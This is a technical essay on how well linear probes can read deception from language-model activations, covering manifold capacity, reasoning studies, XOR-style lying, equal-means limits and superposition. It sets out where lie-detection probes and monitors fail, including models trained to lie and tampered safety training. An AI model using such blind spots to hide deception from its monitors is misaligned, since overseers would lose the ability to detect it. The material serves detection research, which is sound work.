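Averages over random labels describe how flexibly a layer can sort its categories. Someone building a deception probe cares about a single labelling, deceptive against honest. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a version of capacity for this case. It takes four steps:

1. Multiply every activation by its label, +1 for deceptive and −1 for honest. A hyperplane through the origin separates the classes exactly when all these signed activations lie on its positive side.
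2. Form the cone of the signed activations, which contains all their weighted sums with weights that are never negative.
3. Draw a random Gaussian vector with as many entries as the layer is wide, find the closest point to it in the cone, and square that point's distance from the origin.
4. Average over many draws. The result is N*, and the capacity is 2/N*, where the 2 stands for the two classes.

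N* is roughly the smallest number of random directions onto which you can project the activations and still separate the classes with a hyperplane.

The square from the introduction shows how this behaves. Its deceptive corners were on the left and its honest corners on the right. With the origin at the centre, the corners are (±1, ±1), and the signed activations span a cone with an angle of 90°. In two dimensions, N* for a cone narrower than 180° is ½ plus the angle divided by 180°. Moving the two classes closer together or further apart changes the angle:

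| Arrangement | Does a line separate the classes? | N* | Capacity 2/N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes at x = ±10 | yes | 0.56 | 3.6 |
| Classes at x = ±1 | yes | 1 | 2 |
| Classes at x = ±0.1 | yes | 1.44 | 1.4 |
| Opposite corners share a label (XOR) | no | 2 | 1 |

A linear probe could score 100% in each of the first three rows, even though capacity falls by more than half across them. Capacity depends on how large the difference between the classes is compared with the variation within them, and it can keep changing when accuracy is already 100%.

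Like training accuracy, the number needs a baseline. If 256 activations are linearly independent and their labels are random, N* averages exactly 128, which matches Cover's capacity of two points per dimension. The value of 2/N* is then 0.016, so even a capacity of 0.1 would be far above chance for a sample of that size.

Chou and colleagues average the same kind of projection over random labels as well as over random vectors. The resulting capacity for random labels can differ from the capacity for the given labels. A layer may keep 50 scenarios apart, which gives it a high capacity for random labels, without arranging them in a way that favours the division into lies and honest replies. Another layer may mix the scenarios together but shift every lie in the same direction. For deception, the capacity for the given labels matters, and the capacity for random labels shows how much separation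 to expect from the scenarios alone.

Capacity also differs from what a probe can achieve. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network*, a study of smell and memory, explains that capacity reflects how many randomly chosen neurons a classifier would need, not how well the best classifier would perform with access to all of them. A linear probe on a language model has access to every dimension of an activation, so it can pick out one useful direction among 4,096, however small the difference along it.

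### Early measurements in language models

Mamou, Le and colleagues (2020) extended the method to transformers in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*. They studied BERT, three related models and the first GPT, all of which are now outdated. One kind of manifold consisted of the activations for 50 occurrences of the same word, and another of the activations for 50 words with the same part of speech.

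When the model could see the words, the capacity for parts of speech fell from layer to layer. Earlier work had found that probes for parts of speech become more accurate in later layers. Mamou and colleagues reproduced that rise with classifiers trained on 80% of the data, but accuracy fell across the layers when they trained on only 10%. They attribute this to parts of speech becoming more entangled across the vocabulary while the different uses of each word move apart. A probe with enough examples can make use of the separation between a word's uses. This was an early sign that capacity and probe accuracy can move in opposite directions in the same activations.

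In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sentences, each labeled with one of five emotions, one of five topics and one of five intents (such as being humorous). They then asked language models to name the category, giving them either an instruction or a few solved examples.

With five solved examples in the prompt, accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6, depending on which examples were used. The capacity of the last token's activations in the final layer hardly changed, and even in the runs with the lowest accuracy it was well above the capacity after an instruction. When the examples used scrambled labels, such as "Anger" for joyful sentences, the model failed to follow the new labels, but the categories remained as separable as before. Kirsanov and colleagues therefore distinguish how separable the categories are from how well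 the model's output layer lines up with them, since a poor match between the two can produce a wrong answer even when the categories are separable.

People who build deception probes hope for this gap, since a probe is useful when it can detect something that the model's text leaves out. But the study is a limited guide to deception because the sentences were synthetic, the model could name every category in one word, and its wrong answers were mistakes rather than lies.

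The study also found that solved examples for one task, such as emotion, raised the capacity for topic and intent in the earlier layers. In the last layers, further examples lowered it, and the categories that the prompt didn't ask about became less separable as the model prepared its answer. Nobody seems to have tested whether deception behaves the same way. If it does, it would be harder to separate with probes on the last layers than on earlier ones, because prompts rarely ask a model whether it is lying.

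### Capacity during reasoning

Chun and colleagues measured how capacity changed as models wrote out their reasoning. In the main task, models evaluated nested logical expressions such as ((True and False) or (True xor True)). Each expression forms a tree of operations. In this example, both inner operations evaluate to False, so the outer one does too. The dataset contained 256 expressions, half true and half false, each with 31 operations, or nodes, in five levels.

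The main model, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, solved the nodes one at a time, writing a header, a line for the logic and a line for the result for each. It got 254 of the 256 final answers right. When it had to answer immediately, it got 59% right, compared with 50% for guessing, so it evidently needed the written steps.

The fixed format let the researchers compare the same moment across all 256 expressions. At each moment, they split the activations into two classes by the true value of one node and calculated 2/N*. For the result line, they used the last token before the model wrote "True" or "False", when the text did not yet contain the answer.

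In layer 20, the capacity for a node rose while the model was working on that node, peaked just before the result, and then fell quickly to its baseline. It rose again, to a lower peak, when the model needed the value for the next operation up the tree. Linear probes on the same activations were also most accurate around the time of the computation, but their accuracy stayed above 90% while the model worked through the next two nodes, even though the capacity was by then close to the random baseline.

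The second task was closer to ordinary language. Each of 256 short paragraphs gave an applicant's age, income, credit score and savings, mixed in with irrelevant details. The model had to check four criteria, combine them into two groups and decide whether the applicant was eligible. Chun and colleagues found the same rise and fall, including when the model reasoned in free sentences with only a short tag at the start of each line.

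| Task | Model | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Logic trees | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 254 of 256 |
| Logic trees | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 248 of 256 |
| Logic trees | gpt-oss-20b | 200 of 256 |
| Eligibility, fixed format | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 256 of 256 |
| Eligibility, free sentences | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 213 of 256 |
| Eligibility, free sentences | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 166 of 256 |

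The pattern appeared in all six settings, though the weaker performance of gpt-oss-20b and the smaller Qwen model makes their results less informative.

The second peak does not depend on the model being about to write down the two earlier results. The model normally writes them again when it combines them, so the activations could have been preparing those words rather than reflecting computation. But the capacity for the two results still rose when Ministral was made to replace the logic line with a row of asterisks.

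They also compared the directions of the widest-margin hyperplanes. For a given node, the direction that separated true from false while the model was solving it was mostly perpendicular to the direction when the model later recalled it. During recall, all the nodes used as left-hand inputs shared one direction, and all the right-hand inputs shared another. The model can thus represent the same fact along different directions at different moments, so a probe fitted at one position in a reply may miss the fact at another, even if the model still holds the information.

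### Retained and ready information

Chun and colleagues use probe accuracy to measure whether information is retained, and capacity to measure whether it is ready. Information is retained if a trained probe can recover it. It is ready if the classes are far enough apart, relative to everything else in the activations, for a high capacity. They propose that the model makes a value ready when a computation requires it and rotates it away afterwards. This would save space, because they estimate that the activations filled only about ten dimensions, too few for all 31 values to be prominent at once.

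The measurements are clear, but the interpretation goes beyond them. Suppose activations fill exactly ten dimensions, and true and false differ along only one. If that difference is much larger than the variation along the other nine, N* is close to ½ and the capacity is close to 4. As the difference shrinks towards zero, N* approaches 9½ and the capacity falls to 0.21, barely above the 0.2 for classes that no hyperplane through the origin can separate. Yet without noise, a probe along the one dimension where true and false differ classifies every example correctly, however small the difference. The fall in capacity in the experiment could therefore mean that the difference between true and false became small compared with the variation from the next node's computation.

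The model may still be able to use a small difference, because later layers read activations through trained weights rather than random projections, and trained weights can amplify a faint direction just as a probe does. Testing whether the model can still use a value when its capacity is low would require intervening on the activations, for example with amnesic probing. The asterisk experiment changed only the text. Chun and colleagues also found that the model attended more strongly to an earlier node when that node's capacity was high (a correlation of 0.72 for direct inputs). This fits their account but doesn't show which causes which.

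They also acknowledge that the models are small or medium-sized, that both tasks have a fixed tree of steps, and that capacity cannot detect information a model stores nonlinearly.

Retained information may be enough to catch lies, because a monitor is itself a trained readout and can use information that the model's next layer does not. Readiness would matter more for choosing where to read the activations, since a larger difference between the classes makes the readout less sensitive to noise.

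### Deception and harmful intent

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of manifold capacity for deception or harmful intent. The closest studies measure other aspects of the geometry.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) compares honest and dishonest conditions in five model architectures, using training on wrong answers to produce the dishonesty. It reports the number of dimensions that the activations fill and the Fisher ratio, which compares the distance between the class averages with the spread inside the classes. It also controls for reply length and keeps replies to the same question together when splitting the data. Like capacity, the Fisher ratio weighs signal against spread, but it summarises each class by its average and variance, whereas capacity depends on the outermost points,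 which limit where a separating hyperplane can go.

*Think Before You Lie* (2026) comes closer to measuring a manifold's size. It found that deceptive answers were less stable than honest ones. They flipped more often when the experimenters paraphrased the question, resampled the answer or added noise to the activations. The paper hypothesizes that deception occupies narrower regions of activation space. If so, deceptive manifolds may have a small radius, which would make them easier to separate. But the experiments concern the boundary at which the model changes its answer, and a region can be narrow in that sense even if deceptive activations as a whole are widely scattered.

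*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) uses the separation between harmful and benign classes to check whether someone has tampered with a model's safety training. Some modifications collapse or rotate that separation, while others leave it intact. The method classified 10 of 14 model configurations correctly.

The method of Chun and colleagues would apply to deception with little change. It needs activations from deceptive and honest replies at comparable moments, and such datasets exist. Wrong labels would be a problem, because each one adds a vector to the cone that points away from the rest of its class. In the square, one extra copy of a deceptive corner with the label "honest" raises N* from 1 to 1.5. Capacity, like probes, would also need a control for scenarios, since a layer that only separates scenarios can give a high capacity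 for any labelling that gives all replies in a scenario the same label. If each scenario produces only lies or only honest replies, researchers would have to shuffle the labels among whole scenarios and check that the true labels give a clearly smaller N*.

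## Which concepts can no linear probe read?

Capacity measures how many labellings a hyperplane can realise. A deception probe needs only one particular labelling, which a hyperplane may be unable to realise even in a layer with high capacity. If the convex hulls of the activations for lies and honest replies overlap, no linear probe can separate the two perfectly, though one might still separate them well. If the two sets of activations have the same mean, the usual training methods find no direction that distinguishes them.

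### Overlapping hulls

You can always divide d + 2 points in d dimensions into two groups whose convex hulls share a point, so no hyperplane separates the groups (Radon's theorem, 1921).

To prove it, give each point xᵢ an unknown multiplier cᵢ and require

Σ cᵢxᵢ = 0 and Σ cᵢ = 0.

The first condition gives d equations, one for each coordinate, and the second gives one more. There are d + 2 unknowns and only d + 1 equations, so some solution is not all zeros. The points with positive multipliers form one group, and the rest form the other. If the positive multipliers add up to C, the negative ones add up to −C. Moving the negative terms of the first equation to the other side and dividing by C makes each side a weighted average of one group. Both sides are the same point, so that point lies in both hulls.

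Radon's theorem implies that a line can realise at most 14 of the 16 labellings of four points in a plane. Similarly, in any model of width 4,096, every set of 4,098 activations has a labelling that no hyperplane can realise. But if the points are in general position, Cover's formula leaves only two such labellings out of 2⁴⁰⁹⁸, the division given by Radon's theorem and the same division with the labels swapped. Radon's theorem alone is therefore no reason to expect a probe for a particular concept to fail.

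By Kirchberger's theorem, if no hyperplane separates two finite classes in d dimensions, then some subset of at most d + 2 points is also inseparable. In a plane, for example, a single lie inside the triangle formed by three honest replies makes the classes inseparable, so a few wrong labels can destroy separability.

### Equal class means

A stronger obstacle arises when positive and negative examples have the same average activation. Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear predictor then has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, which gives every example the same score. This holds for every convex loss, including logistic loss and squared error.

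Because the two classes have the same average activation, a constant predictor does at least as well as any linear probe w·x + b under a convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss of an average score is never more than the average of the losses (Jensen's inequality), so replacing every example's score with the average score of its class cannot raise the expected loss. The average score of a class is the probe's score on the class's average activation, which is the same for both classes. After the replacement, every example therefore has the same score, which a constant predictor can also give.

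The converse also holds. Suppose the class means μ₊ and μ₋ differ, and start from the best constant predictor under the logistic loss, which gives every example a probability equal to the share of positives, π. At that point the gradient of the loss with respect to w is

π(1 − π)(μ₋ − μ₊).

This is not zero, so a small step of w towards μ₊ − μ₋ lowers the loss. Any difference in means, however small, gives a linear probe something to use. (In a finite sample the means always differ a little by luck, so a probe will find some direction, but that direction is useless on new data.)

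Belrose and colleagues use the theorem to erase concepts. Their method, LEACE, makes the smallest change to the activations, in mean squared distance, that gives all classes the same mean. It rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, projects out the directions that correlate with the label, and undoes the rescaling. A non-linear classifier may still be able to read the concept afterwards.

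Accuracy and AUROC are not convex losses, so the theorem doesn't directly limit them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that some directions can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when the two classes have equal means. Suppose that along one direction every honest reply scores 0, 90% of lies score 1, and the other 10% score −9. Both classes average 0, but the AUROC is 0.9, and a threshold of 0.5 flags 90% of the lies and no honest replies.

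Logistic regression, the standard method, would miss this direction even though a useful hyperplane exists. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* explains, a probe that minimises a strictly convex loss on such data gives every example the same score, so its AUROC on that data is exactly 0.5.

### Lying as an exclusive or

Whether a reply is a lie depends on what the model believes and what it asserts. Let b be +1 if the model believes a statement is true and −1 if it believes the statement is false. Let a be +1 if the model asserts the statement and −1 if it denies it. The reply is a lie when a ≠ b, so lying is the XOR of belief and assertion.

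Suppose a layer stores both of these linearly:

x = b·u + a·v + noise,

where u and v are fixed vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. The noise is independent of a and b and symmetric, so that any noise vector is as likely as its negative. If all four combinations are equally common, the picture is the square with labelled corners again:

| Belief b | Assertion a | Reply | Average activation |
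|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | honest | u + v |
| −1 | −1 | honest | −u − v |
| +1 | −1 | lie | u − v |
| −1 | +1 | lie | −u + v |

The representations of honest replies and of lies both average zero. By the equal-means theorem, no linear predictor of lying does better than a constant prediction, even though one linear probe could read the belief perfectly and another could read the assertion.

In this example, every direction also has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Reversing the sign of every activation leaves the set of lies and the set of honest replies unchanged, so the scores of both classes along any direction are symmetric about the same value. A random lie is therefore as likely to score below a random honest reply as above it.

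A linear probe can still be useful. Suppose it scores each activation by (u − v)·x. With little noise, honest replies score about 0, half the lies score about 2, and the other half score about −2. A threshold of 1 catches the lies in which the model denies something it believes, but misses all those in which it asserts something it disbelieves. It raises almost no false alarms, so its accuracy is 75%. No linear probe can do better here, because it would have to classify all four corners correctly.

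A second probe in the opposite direction would catch the remaining lies, so an alarm that goes off when either probe fires detects every lie. Or a monitor could read b with a linear truth probe and get a from the text, where it is usually visible. The example rules out detecting lies with a single hyperplane, but combining linear probes with one non-linear step still works.

A single hyperplane also works if the layer contains the missing combination. The product ab is +1 for honest replies and −1 for lies, so add a term along a third direction t, at right angles to both u and v:

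x = b·u + a·v + ab·t + noise.

The class means are now t and −t. The four average activations form a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate the corners of a tetrahedron however they are labelled. How well the probe works depends on the length of t compared with the noise. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction and t has length τ, a probe along t has an AUROC of Φ(√2·τ/σ). This is 0.92 for τ = σ and 0.998 for τ = 2σ.

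A lie direction of this sort is a "deception" feature that activates whenever the model deceives, which Smith and colleagues call the easiest possible case for a detector that reads a model's internals. They add that such a feature might be only a by-product of the deception.

### What a probe learns when the model mostly asserts

Many datasets contain far more assertions than denials. Suppose the model asserts 90% of statements, regardless of whether it believes them, and the layer has no ab term. The mean for lies then differs from the mean for honest replies by −1.6u, which points toward disbelief, so the probe learns to detect disbelief. Since the model asserts most of the statements it disbelieves, the probe also detects most lies, although the layer has no direction for lying. Without noise, its AUROC for lies equals the share of statements that the model asserts, which is 0.9 here.

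If the model asserts every statement, the labels "false" and "lie" are the same, so a probe for falsehood detects lies with an AUROC of 1. But when the model denies statements, the same probe flags honest denials of falsehoods and misses dishonest denials of truths.

Adding the ab term doesn't fix this, because ab always equals b in a dataset without denials. A probe trained on such a dataset can't learn the difference between falsehood and lying, even when the layer represents both. The difference of means points along −(u + t), a mixture of "false" and "lie". On denials, belief contributes b(u − t) to the activation, so it changes the score by −b(1 − τ²). If t is shorter than u, lies still score below honest replies. The probe is at chance if t and u have the same length, and it ranks lies correctly only if t is longer.

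In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) produced the same confusion in truth probes. In a game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, which the model should report correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so training a probe only on allies does not determine which of the two it learns to read. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to every rival, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both allies and rivals reached 1.000 at the same layer. It had about twice as many training examples, which may account for some of the gain, but its success shows that the true bit was still present at that layer.

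Negation causes a similar problem. Jayabahu reports that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found in 2024 that a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with a direction whose meaning flips when a sentence contains a negation, and that adding negated statements to the training data separates the two. Other confounds cause the same problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that many existing probes track whether a reply follows instructions.

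### Concepts on a curve

Some concepts have more than two values, and a model may arrange those values along a curve. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and looked for clusters of directions that together span a circle. They also showed, by intervening on the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, that these models use the circles to add days and months, for example to work out which day comes two days after Monday.

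A point at angle θ on a circle of radius 1 has coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), so the score of a linear probe is

w·x + b = ‖w‖ cos(θ − φ) + b,

where φ is the angle of w. This score is above a given threshold on a single unbroken arc. A probe can therefore pick out the weekend, the winter months or any single day. It cannot pick out the months with 31 days, which are scattered around the circle.

Seven days evenly spaced on a circle have 7 × 6 = 42 arcs that contain some but not all of them. Including "all days" and "no days", a line can produce only 44 of the 128 possible labellings. Cover's formula gives the same count for seven points in a plane. For twelve months, a line can produce 134 of 4,096 labellings.

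If you label every other month as positive, the six positive months form a regular hexagon around the centre, and so do the other six. Both classes therefore have the same mean, so the equal-means theorem applies. A layer can make the labels linearly readable by bending the curve into more dimensions. For example, a coordinate that follows cos 6θ is +1 and −1 for alternate months, so a probe can read the labels from it. This coordinate plays the same role as the ab term in the model of lying.

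In a real model, the representations of the months also differ along directions outside the circle. With enough of these directions, a probe could memorise which of the twelve months have 31 days, much as control-task probes memorise a tag for each word. The limit on arcs therefore applies only to what a probe can read from the circle itself. Engels and colleagues clarify that their features are non-linear only in that they need more than one dimension, since each circle still lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

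A trained network can also encode a feature along a straight line in a way that a linear probe cannot read. *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, published in 2026 by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, provides a small network that predicts eight properties of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food. After one of the network's layers, seven of the properties are represented linearly, and the task is to find the one that is not.

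The exception is whether the text mentions a country. At a layer 64 numbers wide, one solver's linear probes had an AUROC above 0.99 for the other seven properties but only 0.487 for countries. A small neural network trained as a probe on the same activations reached 0.987, and the probed model's final prediction was more than 95% accurate.

The solver traced the country feature to the direction for food. Texts about food lie on one side of zero along this direction and other texts lie on the other side. Texts that mention a country lie close to zero on either side, while texts that don't lie further out. Simplified, the order along the line is:

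| Position | Mentions food | Mentions a country |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | no | no |
| −1 | no | yes |
| +1 | yes | yes |
| +3 | yes | no |

Both country classes average zero, so a linear probe cannot tell them apart. Squaring the position makes the feature readable, and the squared food score alone predicted countries with an AUROC of 0.976. The puzzle shows that a network can store and use a feature that linear probes miss completely. BlueDot designed the network to have such a feature, so the result is not evidence of how often this happens in ordinary language models.

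### Models can compute the missing combination

The main reply to these examples is that a model has many non-linear layers and may compute the combination that a linear probe cannot. In principle, a single layer is enough. In the model of lying, two neurons can compute max(0, b − a) and max(0, a − b). Their outputs sum to 2 for every lie and 0 for every honest reply, so a linear probe on the next activation can separate the two perfectly.

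Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, tested whether language models represent the XOR of two features even when it seems useless to them, and expected that they would not. The test used 3,000 statements about which country a city is in. Half were negated, and each was prefixed with either "Alice:" or "Bob:". Linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B had to predict the XOR of "contains Alice" and "contains not".

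The probes were nearly perfect on the 600 statements kept for testing. Perfect training accuracy alone would have meant little, because a linear probe can fit almost any labels on 2,400 statements in 5,120 dimensions. The baseline for the test result is 75% rather than 50%, because a probe could score 75% just by detecting whether a statement contains "Alice" or "not". This OR is linearly readable whenever its two parts are, and it agrees with the XOR in three of the four cases.

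When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still read the individual words but no longer beat 75% accuracy on the XOR, so the result depends on something the model learned in training. The activations also varied strongly with "not" and "Alice", while the XOR showed up only in directions with much less variation.

Commenters on the post reported mixed results when they tried to replicate it. One, using a different model and Amazon product reviews, got over 90% accuracy for "Alice" and for positive sentiment but at most 75% for their XOR. Another reported that probes on Pythia-70m, a very small model, beat 75% only at the last layer and at step 16,000 of its training. Commenters also found a flaw in the original test. In a small, balanced dataset, any word that happens to appear more often with true statements in the training set must appear more often with false ones in the test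 set, which can push test accuracy below 50%. Because this lowers scores, it cannot explain the high accuracy on the XOR. Marks later ran a version with 10,000 inputs to avoid the problem.

One proposed explanation is that models write each feature slightly differently depending on which others are present. Suppose a layer writes belief along u + δ when the model asserts a statement and along u − δ when it denies it. The contribution of belief is then

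b(u + aδ) = b·u + ab·δ.

The second term is the missing combination, with δ in place of t. Any systematic interference between two features therefore makes their XOR linearly readable to some degree, even if the model never uses the XOR. Such a direction would be weak, as Marks found.

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) shows how XORs can also come from ordinary computation. Newgas trained a one-layer network with 100 inputs, only three of them on at a time, so that a linear readout could give the AND of any two inputs. Each neuron learned two weights, one positive and one negative, and applied one of them to each input. For any pair of inputs, this divides the neurons into four groups, according to which weight each input gets. The groups respond differently enough that a linear readout can combine them to reproduce any function of the two inputs, including XOR.

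In Newgas's simplified numbers, the readout for AND multiplies each group's output by a weight of 4 or −4. Solving the same equations for XOR gives weights of 6.7 for two of the groups, −13.3 for the third and 0 for the fourth. Larger weights amplify the noise from the other inputs, so XOR is readable but less reliably than AND.

Models can also compute an XOR because a task requires it. In a harder version of Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives the lengths of two queues and a rule, such as "the bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q". Other prompts use "more" instead of "fewer", so the bit is the XOR of which queue is longer and which rule applies. In Gemma-2-9B, linear probes for the bit were at chance up to layer 16 and perfect by layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit, probes could read it by layer 4. A researcher who tested only layer 16 might have concluded that the concept was not linear.

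The same structure appears in the Othello result from the introduction, where linear probes read ownership far better than colour. A black piece is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so colour is the XOR of ownership and turn. The model evidently had no strong direction for colour, perhaps because it could predict legal moves from ownership alone. A proof that no linear probe can read a concept therefore applies only to one layer of one model, and the next layer may compute a direction for that concept.

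### Information that is not there

In all these examples the activation contains the answer in a form that a linear probe cannot read, but sometimes the activation doesn't contain the answer at all. If two people ask the same question in the same words, one out of curiosity and the other planning to poison someone, the model computes the same activations for both at every layer. No probe, linear or nonlinear, can tell which one intends harm.

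To check whether information is missing from an activation or just not linearly readable, researchers usually train a non-linear probe. If it succeeds where a linear probe fails, as in the BlueDot puzzle, the information is present in a non-linear form. If both fail, the information may be absent or in another token's activation, or the non-linear probe may have been too small or trained on too few examples. In the queue game, the last token's activation at layer 16 may not yet contain the numbers from earlier in the prompt, in which case a non-linear probe at that position would also have failed.

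Information can also be present but too hard to extract. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can identify the members of certain sets defined by pseudorandom functions noticeably better than by guessing. However, a model that acts on such a set must itself compute which inputs belong to it.

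### Sentences about the probe itself

In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma (2026) makes a logical rather than geometric argument against truth probes. It adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's proof that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a complete definition of truth for its own sentences. Jansma's example is the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." The sentence is true if the probe scores it as false and false if the probe scores it as true, so the probe is wrong either way.

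The argument is valid for both linear and non-linear probes. It proves that no probe can be right about every sentence in a language that, like English, can describe the probe and its output.

Jansma also ran an experiment on Qwen3.5-4B. A simple truth probe, trained on 120 labelled sentences, classified 94% of 36 new ones correctly and had an AUROC of 0.98. Its only mistakes were on arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five". Its results were erratic on sentences about its own score, but it handled "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone was not the problem. Jansma calls this a very small toy example, and the proof does not depend on its results.

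Allowing degrees of truth between 0 and 1 helps only partly. "This sentence is not true" can consistently have the value ½, which solves x = 1 − x. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent value, because a score below 0.5 would make it true and a score of 0.5 or more would make it false.

The argument guarantees errors on sentences that refer to the probe's own output, but it sets no limit on how accurate the probe can be on ordinary statements about cities, chemistry or what a model did with a user's files. People have the same weakness, because nobody can correctly answer yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?" A second probe could classify the first probe's problem sentence correctly.

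The argument also doesn't rule out a perfect probe for belief, which is what lie detection requires. The sentence "The belief probe reports that the model does not believe this sentence" is false if the model believes it, because an accurate probe reports the belief. If the model doesn't believe it, the probe reports that, and the sentence is true. The probe reads the model's belief correctly in both cases, even though the model misjudges the sentence.

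## How many concepts can be linearly readable at once?

The model of lying in the last section stored only two or three concepts, so each could have a direction at right angles to the others. A layer of width d has room for only d such directions, and a language model probably uses far more concepts than that. If a layer stores m > d concepts, some of their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Superposition can work because most concepts are absent from any given text. A recipe for apple pie doesn't involve tax law or chess, for example, so those directions stay unused while the model reads it.

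### Interference

Suppose a layer stores every concept linearly:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m,

where aᵢ is the direction of concept i and zᵢ is how strongly the concept is present. At most k of the z's are non-zero at once. A probe for concept i with weights bᵢ then gives

bᵢ·x = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all other active concepts j.

The first term is the signal and the rest is interference.

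The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three directions in a plane, 120° apart. Any two have a dot product of −½, and each direction serves as its own probe. If one concept is active, its probe reads 1 and the other two read −½. If two are active, their probes read ½ and the third reads −1. A threshold of ¼ classifies every concept correctly in both cases. But if all three are active, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as if none were active, so no decoder, linear or nonlinear, can tell all three from none.

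In high dimensions, even random directions are nearly perpendicular. Two of them typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 1/64 at width 4,096. When m is much larger than d, no arrangement can keep every overlap below roughly that size (the Welch bound). With k other concepts active at strength 1, the overlaps partly cancel, and the interference has a standard deviation of √(k/d). If the layer stores a million concepts in random directions, this gives:

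| Other active concepts | Typical interference | Absent concepts that read above ½ | Share of positives one probe catches at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0 | 100% |
| 50 | 0.11 | about 3 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 700 | 100% |
| 400 | 0.31 | about 55,000 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | about 156,000 | 38% |

With 100 active concepts, a single probe is almost perfect, but a full list of the active concepts would include about 700 wrong entries alongside the 100 right ones.

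The number of concepts that count as readable depends just as much on the measure. Shi and colleagues show that if m concepts vary independently and equally, a linear readout from a representation of width d can explain at most d/m of their variance on average. For a million concepts at width 4,096, that is 0.4%, even though each probe in the third row has an AUROC above 0.9999. Each concept is absent from nearly every input, and small errors on all those inputs add up to far more than the concept's own variance, but each error is too small to cross a detection threshold.

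### Linear representation and linear accessibility

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Conference on Learning Theory), Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that activations are sums of concept directions, as in the first formula above. Linear accessibility means that every concept also has a probe bᵢ whose reading stays within an error ε of zᵢ. They require this accuracy for every combination of up to k active concepts with strengths between −1 and 1. They then ask how wide the layer must be if a designer can choose all the directions and probes.

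If the decoder need not be linear, classical results from compressed sensing give a width of order k·log(m/k). Compressed sensing is the study of recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements. One such decoder, basis pursuit, picks the set of concept strengths with the smallest total absolute strength among those that could have produced the activation. Because it fits all the concept strengths together, it can attribute an overlap to the concept that caused it, whereas a linear probe applies the same weights whatever else is active.

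For linear decoding, Garg and colleagues prove that the width must be at least of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k), and that order k²·log m is enough. With a million concepts, natural logarithms and all constants ignored, the three expressions come to:

| Active concepts k | Non-linear decoding | Linear, lower bound | Linear, enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,400 |
| 30 | 310 | 2,800 | 12,000 |
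| 100 | 920 | 20,000 | 138,000 |

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the table shows that ten times as many active concepts need about ten times the width with a non-linear decoder and about a hundred times with a linear one. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the last row to argue that a typical width of 4,096 is ample for non-linear recovery and far too small for linear recovery. The table is too rough to support this, because it ignores large constants. The construction in Garg and colleagues' proof needs a width of about 4k²·ln(m)/ε², which for k = 10 and ε = ½ is 22,000 rather than 1,400. The lower bound also holds only under a condition on ε, which for ε = ½ and a million concepts allows at most 36 active at once. A version for concepts that are either present or absent covers any k below √m, here 1,000.

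The number of stored concepts is much less of a constraint. The required width depends only on the logarithm of that number, so for a fixed k the number of linearly readable concepts can grow exponentially with the width.

### Where the square comes from

The proof that order k²·log m dimensions are enough uses random directions, with every coordinate equal to 1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap of two directions is then the average of d coin flips of ±1, and the chance that its absolute value exceeds μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs of directions, so once d is above about 4·ln(m)/μ², some choice of directions keeps every overlap below μ. Each direction serves as its own probe. With k active concepts, the interference is at most kμ, so setting μ = ε/k keeps it within ε and makes the required d about 4k²·ln(m)/ε².

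The lower bound is harder because the designer might do better than random. Garg and colleagues put all the numbers bᵢ·aⱼ into a table with m rows and m columns. Its diagonal holds the signals, which must be close to 1, and the rest holds the interference. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The table's rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most d, because all its entries come from vectors with d coordinates.
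2. A table with ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere is nearly the identity matrix, and a 2003 result by Noga Alon shows that its rank must be high. If d is too small, the table therefore has an entry off the diagonal that is larger than ε/k.
3. One such entry is not enough for a contradiction. But the same reasoning applies to any group of m/(4k + 1) concepts, so every group of that size contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
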